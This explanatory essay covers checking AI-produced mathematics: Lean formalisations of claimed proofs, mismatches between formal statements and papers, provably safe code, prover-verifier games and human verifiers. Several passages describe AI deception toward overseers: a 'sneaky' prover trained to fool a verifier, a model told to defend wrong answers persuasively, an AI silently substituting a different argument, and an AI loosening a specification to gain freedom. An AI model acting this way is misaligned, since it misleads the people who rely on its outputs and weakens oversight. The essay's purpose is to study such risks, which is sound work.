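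A readable proof isn't necessarily more reliable, either. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and an expert had been reading for months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems within about eight hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the proof into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that one step on which everything depended was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the proof didn't establish the theorem.

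Many mathematicians treat establishing that a theorem is true and explaining why as separate tasks. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas. Torres reports that Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks extracting its ideas will take years. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao had argued at a congress that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "digestion", which includes explaining a proof, refereeing it and finding the right version of it.

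This position seems the most convincing, because it lets people want an explanation without doubting the theorem. But it assumes that an explanation will come, and the four checks don't guarantee that a proof people can understand exists.

### Explaining the proof

Early work suggests that people can understand at least parts of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki published an atlas that links each part to the Lean code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the proof into three stages:

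1. Number theory gives an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes. For every small $\varepsilon>0$, the sum stays below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ for all $x$ between $Y$ and $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large values of $Y$.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would conflict with this bound, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs zeros on the right of the line with zeros on the left, so there are none on the left either.

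The last two stages use fairly familiar mathematics, and volunteers checked them separately in Lean, with the bound as an explicit assumption. The hard part is proving the bound. Maier explains that Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. According to Alpöge, Claude's idea was to imitate this repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like $\sqrt x$.

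Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original proof, and that the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked. Deleting unused code would have shortened the proof by only about 8 per cent, so Sernau's team had to restructure all of it. They also made a longer edition for human readers, with about 300,000 lines and a guide.

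Rubinstein directed several AI models in writing a 265-page guide for the zeta function alone. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the bound and two further estimates. The bound depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses, and the guide doesn't prove any of them outright. Rubinstein later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, working with Claude, wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved.

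The day before, hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof when Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) appeared on 25 November.

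The proof has been extended without a full explanation of it. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the release, the company Axiom had adapted the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems that it had not yet formalised. Being able to extend a proof is usually a sign of understanding it, but Axiom did this while the readable accounts still relied on the Lean code for parts of the central bound.

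## Formal statements that miss the intended claim

The kernels that accepted the Riemann proof couldn't check that its formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to do that by reading it. In Xena, Buzzard shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard's Lean version takes two lines, and it states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$,

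$$n\ge 3\ \text{ implies }\ a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote that for every $n\ge3$ there *are* natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$. Setting all three numbers to 1 proves it, since $1+1\ne1$. Every kernel would accept the proof, and its author could still name the theorem "Fermat's Last Theorem".

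### Papers and their code

About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 come with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement already, but a reader told that the paper "comes with Lean code" may believe that Lean has checked the conjecture.

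Formal proofs used to be "excruciatingly tedious" to write, as *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts it, so anyone who finished one had spent a long time working with its definitions. An AI system can now produce a formal proof before anyone has read its definitions.

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with a paper quickly, but not if the statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture, without proving it.

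The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty, though the company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The file that contains the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

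He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If one definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning only rules out lists that are too short. If one definition were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be true and easy to prove.

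### A fluid with a contrived force

A formal statement can also match the official wording of a problem and still miss what most experts wanted to know. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and OpenAI published it both as a paper and in Lean.

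According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the main theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting state and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This is one of the alternatives that Charles Fefferman's official problem description from 2000 accepts as a solution.

Most experts, however, had been thinking about a fluid without an external force. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof needs a highly contrived force, unlike any in nature. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force, so the method can't settle the case most experts had in mind. "The most important problem is unsolved", said Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the idea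 of building such forces, points out that every real fluid is subject to some force.

The Lean code states what Fefferman wrote, so better code wouldn't have helped. Anyone who wanted to know about fluids without a force needed to notice that his problem description also allowed a different question.

### The Lean theorem and the written proof

The Lean code has more than 423,500 lines, according to Villatoro (2026) in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*. Few people will learn the argument from it, and most will read OpenAI's 166-page paper instead. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean check gives no assurance that the paper's argument is correct.

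They begin with a much smaller example, the claim that the polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of it and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals $-1$ at $x=0$, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was valid, but the proof they had asked ChatGPT to formalise was still wrong.

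This can happen whenever an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the final version proves the theorem, so the AI may repair a mistake or replace the whole argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first concerns an equation $N\varphi=F$, where $N$ takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the solution using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$:

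$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

The closest theorem in the Lean code needs control over $m+5$ derivatives of $F$, while the paper's estimate needs only $m+4$. Both proofs break $F$ into waves. For a wave of frequency $k$, solving the equation can multiply its size by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by $|k|^m$. Control over $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ limits the wave's original size to about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$, so the result is at most about $|k|^{-3}$. With $m+5$ derivatives, it is at most about $|k|^{-4}$. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, and the sum of $|k|^{-p}$ over such a grid, leaving out $k=0$, is finite if $p > 2$. Both bounds meet this condition, so the difference is no reason to doubt the paper's estimate, but Lean has checked only the weaker estimate, which needs $m+5$ derivatives.

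The other, deeper difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same data must be equal, where the paper bounds a term that involves the pressure. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities in a large region. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound obviously follows from the other. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, whereas the Lean proof uses only a simpler case of that theorem and gets the rest from another inequality. A mistake in this passage of the paper would therefore not affect the Lean proof.

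Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Hansen told the press, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", but added that they weren't calling it correct either. Reed (2026), writing for the news site El-Balad, nevertheless presents the first difference as an error in the Lean proof. It isn't one, because a proof can use a weaker estimate if that is enough. Reed also writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. In the repository, OpenAI promises only formalisations of the "results presented in" the papers. These need not include every intermediate estimate, though readers could easily assume that they do.

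When Reed's article appeared on 8 October, it was still unclear whether OpenAI would change the code or defend it. Villatoro replied three days later that the differences were unsurprising. He had read the paper twice and found its ideas convincing but some of its explanations incomplete. He believed an AI had written the paper as a translation of the finished Lean proof, so the code was what needed checking.

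He goes too far, however, when he says that a conceptual error in any line of the code would destroy the proof. If an intermediate lemma doesn't mean what its name suggests, the kernel still checks that the final theorem follows from what the lemma states. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to mean what people think they mean, and these are a small part of the code.

Lean can convince mathematicians that the theorem is true, but they will still read the paper to find out why. If the paper is wrong, they may learn a false explanation of a true theorem. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want such papers to go through ordinary peer review, even if the code compiles.

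### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook whose author defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets $r=1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. The equation $x_1+x_2-n=0$, for example, has the solution $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$ for every $n$, so there is no $n_e$. A natural Lean translation still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes $n_e=0$ and $r=1$. Lean then confirms that $(1+1)^2=1+2+1$, even though the author's definition gives $r$ no value here.

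A translator would first have to determine whether $n_e$ exists. For polynomials with enough variables, no program can always do this, even with an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to even harder questions, and there is no limit to how hard they can get. So no translator can always either give a faithful translation or correctly say that none exists.

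The result doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" or asks the author to prove that $n_e$ exists, as a good referee would. As far as anyone knows, human translators can't decide all these cases either. The two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof arose for a simpler reason, because the Lean code could pass without following the paper.

Having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English and comparing the two texts doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must still check that the second translation is faithful and that its reasoning matches the original. AI systems can't yet do this reliably. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and it had used AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. In its paper, Meta counted 56 per cent of one book's target statements as formalised,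 but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, couldn't find a single one without a fatal error.

### Programs that carry a proof of safety

Programmers have long had to turn informal intentions into exact instructions. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recounts that when John von Neumann was designing the early computer ENIAC, he expected programming to be mechanical work for low-skilled staff. It became a highly skilled profession instead.

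Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose controlling advanced AI through formal statements about programs. They build on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a formal proof that running it will meet a written specification. Hardware would check the proof and run only programs that have one. The AI that wrote the program could be far more intelligent than its users and might even try to deceive them, but it couldn't prove a false theorem. Checking a proof also takes little computation, and one proof checker they mention has only 300 lines of Python.

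The approach has four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write a program that should meet it.
4. Prove that the program does.

AI would do most of this work, but humans would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them check that nothing is missing. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily.

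In 2023 they considered the third and fourth steps the hard ones. People had written an entire operating system kernel, seL4, with a proof of its properties, but only with enormous effort. AI has since made these steps much easier, as Claude's Lean kernel with its consistency proof shows, though the specification in that case was unusually short and clear.

Even simple specifications can leave gaps. Suppose a program has to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. If the specification also requires the input and output to contain the same numbers, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, because the specification doesn't require each number to appear equally often in both. A proof that either program meets its specification would be valid, even though the program doesn't sort lists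 correctly.

Specifying that an AI "never lies" or "never invents bioweapons", two of the guarantees that Tegmark and Omohundro hope for, is much harder. A formal version of the first would have to define what the system believes and what counts as misleading someone. A formal version of the second would require predicting a molecule's effects on the human body. Some of these requirements may be impossible to write down.

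Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier problems before requirements such as not driving humanity extinct. One of their examples, which they consider quite easy to specify, is that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. A system that provably met this requirement would rule out many of the flaws that attackers use today, but it would still let in a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid.

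For broader requirements, they propose that society agree on safety standards, as it does for new drugs. The comparison is limited because drug regulators don't need a formal definition of "safe"; they judge the results of companies' tests on people. A proof-checking chip can't use judgement, so the specification must already include everything that matters.

Relying on AI to complete the specification also means trusting the AI, which the proof was meant to make unnecessary. An AI system could gain more freedom by leaving out a condition and then correctly proving that its program meets the rest. The Meta textbooks show that AI systems can miss serious mistakes in formal statements even when they aren't trying to deceive anyone. The proposal therefore works best where people can write and check the specification themselves.

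### Partial remedies

The simplest protection is to limit how much people have to read. A reader can check a two-line statement in minutes if its terms come from a trusted library, even when the proof is millions of lines long. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis caused so little trouble partly because its definition was already in Mathlib.

Moving more definitions into a library that experts check spreads the work of checking them among many users, who may notice if something behaves strangely. But a mistake that gets through can also do more damage. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one wrongly translated statement in Mathlib could affect every result built on it.

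Two teams can also formalise the same idea separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. Suppose one team defines a prime as a positive whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, and the other as a positive whole number with exactly two divisors. The proof of equivalence fails at 1, which is prime under the first definition only. This method doesn't help if both teams misunderstand the idea in the same way, which is more likely if they use the same AI model.

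A single team can test a definition by proving facts that ought to follow from it. In the textbook example, trying to prove that $n_e$ exists would have exposed the problem that Lean's default value of 0 hid. For the smallest sporadic group, the team would only need to prove that the defined group is simple and has 7,920 elements, because there is only one such group. Other definitions rarely have such a decisive test, and a definition can pass a weaker test and still be wrong. The proof of the classification theorem is strong evidence that its definitions are right. A newly formalised conjecture has no proof to provide such evidence, so someone has to prove smaller facts about its definitions or read them, which for the Hodge conjecture means reading more than 10,000 lines.

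## Language models as provers, people and models as verifiers

The guarantees of an interactive proof may not hold in practice, because an AI system may not be able to do what an honest prover must, and human verifiers get tired and make mistakes. Researchers have therefore begun to study what happens when a trained model acts as the prover and a person or another model acts as the verifier.

### A model that proves each answer

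Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describe a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model answers 90 per cent of algebra questions correctly, but can't tell whether this answer is correct. Amit and colleagues propose that the model prove each answer to a verifier through an interactive proof. People write the verifier, which is an ordinary program, and prove a bound on its soundness error.

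A model is *Self-Proving* to degree $\beta$ if, on a random question from a stated distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct with probability at least $\beta$. If the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most $s$ (its soundness error), then the model answers correctly with probability at least $\beta-s$.

Their experiment uses greatest common divisors. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and gives the numbers $-1$ and $3$ as its proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that

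$$-1\times 48+3\times 18=6.$$

Any number that divides 48 and 18 also divides the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 6. No proof exists for a wrong answer. If the model answers 3, it can't find two suitable numbers, because every combination of 48 and 18 is a multiple of 6. If it answers 12, it can use $-2$ and $6$, but 12 doesn't divide 18.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train a Self-Proving model. *Transcript Learning* starts from records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier, and trains the model to reproduce them piece by piece. They prove that this can reach any success rate the model is capable of, under simplifying assumptions that include a form of concavity neural networks generally lack. The number of examples in their bound grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, so halving that length cuts the bound to a quarter.

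*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* doesn't need an honest prover. The model interacts with the verifier and is trained to produce more interactions like the ones the verifier accepts. If the verifier never accepts any, the model has nothing to learn from, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their method. But that training often checks an answer against a stored correct one, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

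The experiment used a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. After Transcript Learning, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 60.3 per cent of test pairs. For another 38.5 per cent, the answer was correct but the proof failed. When the training records also showed intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor, the share with a valid proof rose to 96.7 per cent. The model also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the records included.

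The soundness guarantee covers every answer, because it comes from a proof about the verifier's program and doesn't depend on how the model was trained. The 96.7 per cent is only an average over pairs like those in the test. With twenty-digit numbers the model might fail every time, but the user would see the rejections and never accept a wrong answer. A rejection doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Before the training records included extra steps, about 97 per cent of the answers that the verifier rejected were correct.

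The verifier doesn't need help with this problem, because it can run Euclid's algorithm quickly on its own. Amit and colleagues point out that interactive proofs exist for far harder problems, and they leave larger experiments to future work.

### Verifiers that learn

For many questions, such as whether a written solution to a word problem is right, nobody knows how to write a verifier with a proven bound on its soundness error. An alternative is to train the verifier too, in a *prover–verifier game*. The verifier earns a reward for judging correctly, and the prover for convincing it. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021.

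*Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT (Paradise, 2026), compares the possible orders in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies for written proofs of yes-or-no claims. In an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If the verifier must fix its rule before the prover chooses a strategy, every equilibrium gives a complete and sound proof system. If both choose at the same time, some equilibria are useless. For example, the prover may send the same meaningless text for every claim while the verifier ignores it. Neither gains by changing alone, because the verifier would ignore a better proof and would learn nothing from reading the meaningless text.

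In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried such a game on grade-school mathematics, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that a small verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that it also accepts. Between rounds they retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

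The method also reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues called a *legibility tax*. Their model solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find answers, and a translator rewrites the solver's work to make it easier to check but must keep the same answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator's versions 56.9 per cent. Their own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3 per cent. They suggest that part of this gap may arise because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

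Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. Because the translator keeps the solver's answer, it argues for a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong, so the verifier must be able to resist both the translator and the sneaky model. Kim and Lee prove that every equilibrium of their game is complete and sound, but the proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available to choose. A real verifier with 1.5 billion parameters may be far from perfect. In the second round of training, the sneaky model took longer to find convincing wrong solutions, but it still found them.

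In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day extended these games to conversations, including some with several provers and some with zero knowledge. They tested their protocols on small neural networks that had to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, and on a language model that had to decide whether a program is correct, with help from stronger models it couldn't simply trust. They treat the results as support for their theory. The learned verifier only needs to question the provers and doesn't have to see inside them.

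In the graph experiment, the secret-coin protocol's error bound holds for every possible prover, whereas a learned verifier has only an error rate measured on the provers it has been tested against. Its resistance to persuasion may be real and useful, but a new prover might find an argument that none of the others tried. Repeating the test may not help either, just as rerunning a faulty kernel doesn't.

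### A verifier who makes mistakes

A person may make mistakes when carrying out a check, even one that has been proved sound. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how much of the soundness guarantee still holds despite such mistakes. Their verifier is a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

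Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes one check when the person does everything right. Let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the person does everything right. If we assume the worst, that a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, it passes with probability at most

$$\bar q=1-c(1-q).$$

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check sets it to 0 and ends the review. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 100, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 1 per cent.

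This works for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to get rich in a fair game. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise reduces it to 0, so on average the score doesn't grow. Since it starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 per cent. The prover may adapt its answers to the whole conversation, and the person may choose each new check based on earlier answers, provided the limits $q$ and $c$ still hold. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the person believed beforehand, so the score alone doesn't determine it.

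Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time. If the person checking never makes mistakes, each passed check doubles the score, and the person accepts the claim after seven passes. If the person carries out only 90 per cent of checks correctly, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.8, and the person accepts after eight.

A true claim must be accepted in all eight passes, and a person who misreads a correct answer may reject it. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee only a $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, chance that a true claim is accepted, even if the model answers every question adequately. Lowering the chance of false acceptance to one in 10,000 takes 16 passes, which reduces the guarantee for a true claim to 19 per cent. The guarantee is lower still if the model sometimes gives inadequate answers.

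A review therefore needs enough checks to avoid accepting too many false claims, but not so many that it rejects too many true ones. In one of their examples, a false claim passes a correctly executed check at most 20 per cent of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5 per cent and drops by a tenth of a percentage point with each check. They want to accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and reject at most 20 per cent of true ones. Any review of 2 to 11 checks meets both limits. With a less reliable person or weaker checks, there may be no number of checks that meets both.

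The hardest number to justify is $c$, because it has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model gives correct information in a deliberately confusing form. An average success rate from an experiment with many people wouldn't establish this. Zhang and colleagues ran no tests with people, but they cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

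### A matrix product and a schedule

Whether a review is practical depends largely on how likely each check is to expose a false claim. A good case is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for products of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

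The claim is that the three matrices satisfy $AB=C$, but the last entry of $C$ should be 8. The verifier picks a random column $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$, which avoids multiplying $A$ by $B$. For $t=(1,1)$, $A(Bt)$ is $(8,18)$ and $Ct$ is $(8,19)$, so the claim fails. For $t=(1,0)$, both are $(4,10)$, and the verifier misses the error.

In general, if $C$ is wrong in column $k$ of some row, changing the $k$th entry of $t$ from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the difference between the two results in that row. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so a false claim fails with probability at least one half, even if only one entry is wrong. Running the test correctly seven times reduces the chance of accepting a false product to below 1 per cent. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the seven tests take about 42 million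 additions and multiplications, compared with two billion for multiplying the matrices in the usual way.

Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one direct multiplication for matrices of 20 rows and columns. In both cases the person uses a calculator that makes no arithmetic errors, but the person may use it wrongly. The aim is to accept at most 5 per cent of false products and at least 90 per cent of true ones. Under their assumptions about human effort, five tests keep false acceptance below 3.3 per cent and accept a true product at least 91 per cent of the time. Four tests would be too few to meet both targets, and six would be too many. The direct method accepts more true products, but its upper limit on false acceptance is 6.2 per cent, which is above the target. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the direct calculation put half as much mental load on the person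 as assumed, it would meet both targets too.

Suppose a language model proposes a conference schedule that must meet 50 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and the schedule breaks exactly one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random finds the broken one with probability 1/50. After $n$ correct random checks, the chance of having missed it is $0.98^n$, which falls to 1 per cent after 228 checks. Checking all 50 requirements correctly once would be certain to find it.

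The organiser could avoid drawing the same requirement twice, but this doesn't save anything either. After 49 different checks, there is still a 2 per cent chance that the conflict is in the one that remains. Random checks would work well if conflicts were common. With ten broken requirements, 21 checks would be enough. (This is why a PCP encodes a proof so that any error shows up in many places.)

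Human mistakes make the random method even worse by comparison. If the organiser gets 99 per cent of checks right, the rule requires 231 passes, and a schedule without conflicts is guaranteed only a 10 per cent chance of passing them all. Checking each requirement once also limits false acceptance to 1 per cent, because the organiser would have to make a mistake on the requirement that the schedule breaks. A correct schedule then has at least a 60 per cent chance of passing. Rechecking any apparent conflict before rejecting the schedule would help further, though this would need its own analysis.

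An organiser would naturally want to ask about whatever looks suspicious instead of drawing requirements at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this, and such questions may well find the conflict sooner, but only the random draws come with a guarantee. In their example, with 100 requirements, 90 per cent reliability and a 5 per cent limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs 332 passes if every question is random. If only one question in five is random, the number rises to 1,663.

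### Models questioning models

Most questions people ask a language model have no complete list of requirements and no test like Freivalds'. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a method that keeps only the form of an interactive proof. One language model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. A second, usually weaker model can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds least convincing. The exchange lasts up to twelve turns, and neither model receives special training. Sedoc and colleagues state that the usual guarantees don't apply, because the prover may argue well for a wrong answer and the verifier may overlook the flaw.

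Zhang and colleagues asked whether answers are more often right when the verifier accepts them and the prover has never changed them. They used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects. The table shows the results they reported. "Accepted" means that the verifier accepted the answer and the prover never changed it.

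| Test | Prover and verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 15% | 22% |
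| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 59% | 31% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful signal for the Claude and GPT pairs. The Gemini prover made few mistakes for its verifier to catch. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones, though the difference in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest could be due to chance. Someone who had learned to trust Haiku's verdicts on the easier questions would have had no warning that they were no longer informative. The stronger verifier on that test accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but it still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

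The rates can also differ for the same two models. Sedoc and colleagues report in a table that Haiku accepted 77 per cent of Sonnet's answers on GPQA Diamond and that 84.2 per cent of those were right. In the results behind the table, Haiku accepted 55 per cent, and 93.5 per cent of those were right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on GPQA Diamond. They gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which didn't know about this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6 per cent). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence had to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's own mistakes, 15 per cent, probably because those fall mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also more likely to be wrong, while the deception test included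 all the easy questions too. A prover trained specifically to persuade Haiku could succeed more often than any of these rates suggest.

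## A warhead and a quantum computer: claims about physical objects

In most of the cases so far, the claim was about something the verifier could receive as data, such as a graph, a formula or a written answer. A nuclear warhead is a physical object, so an inspector who wants to know whether a sealed container holds a real one has to measure it. But ordinary measurements would reveal the warhead's design, which the owner wants to keep secret.

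### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can check by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered stored warheads would need a way to tell real ones from dummies, since a country might hand over dummies for destruction and keep the real warheads. An electronic device could measure each item and show only a green or red light. But the owner could tamper with the device to pass dummies, and the inspector could tamper with it to record the warhead's design.

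Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to verify a warhead without ever recording its design. Two years earlier, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, they explained the idea with marbles. Suppose a prover wants to show that two bags hold equally many marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. The verifier picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. The prover then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the verifier checks that the totals match. If the bags differ, she can compensate by making one pair of buckets unequal, but this works only if the verifier leaves that pair for last, which has a one in ten chance of happening.

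The warhead method uses neutrons instead of marbles. They pass through the object and hit detectors behind it, and the number that reach each detector depends on the material in between. Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 600 behind a genuine warhead. The warhead's owner, called the host, preloads the detector with a count of 400.

1. Both sides agree on a reference warhead that they accept as genuine, and on the total that every detector should show, here 1,000.
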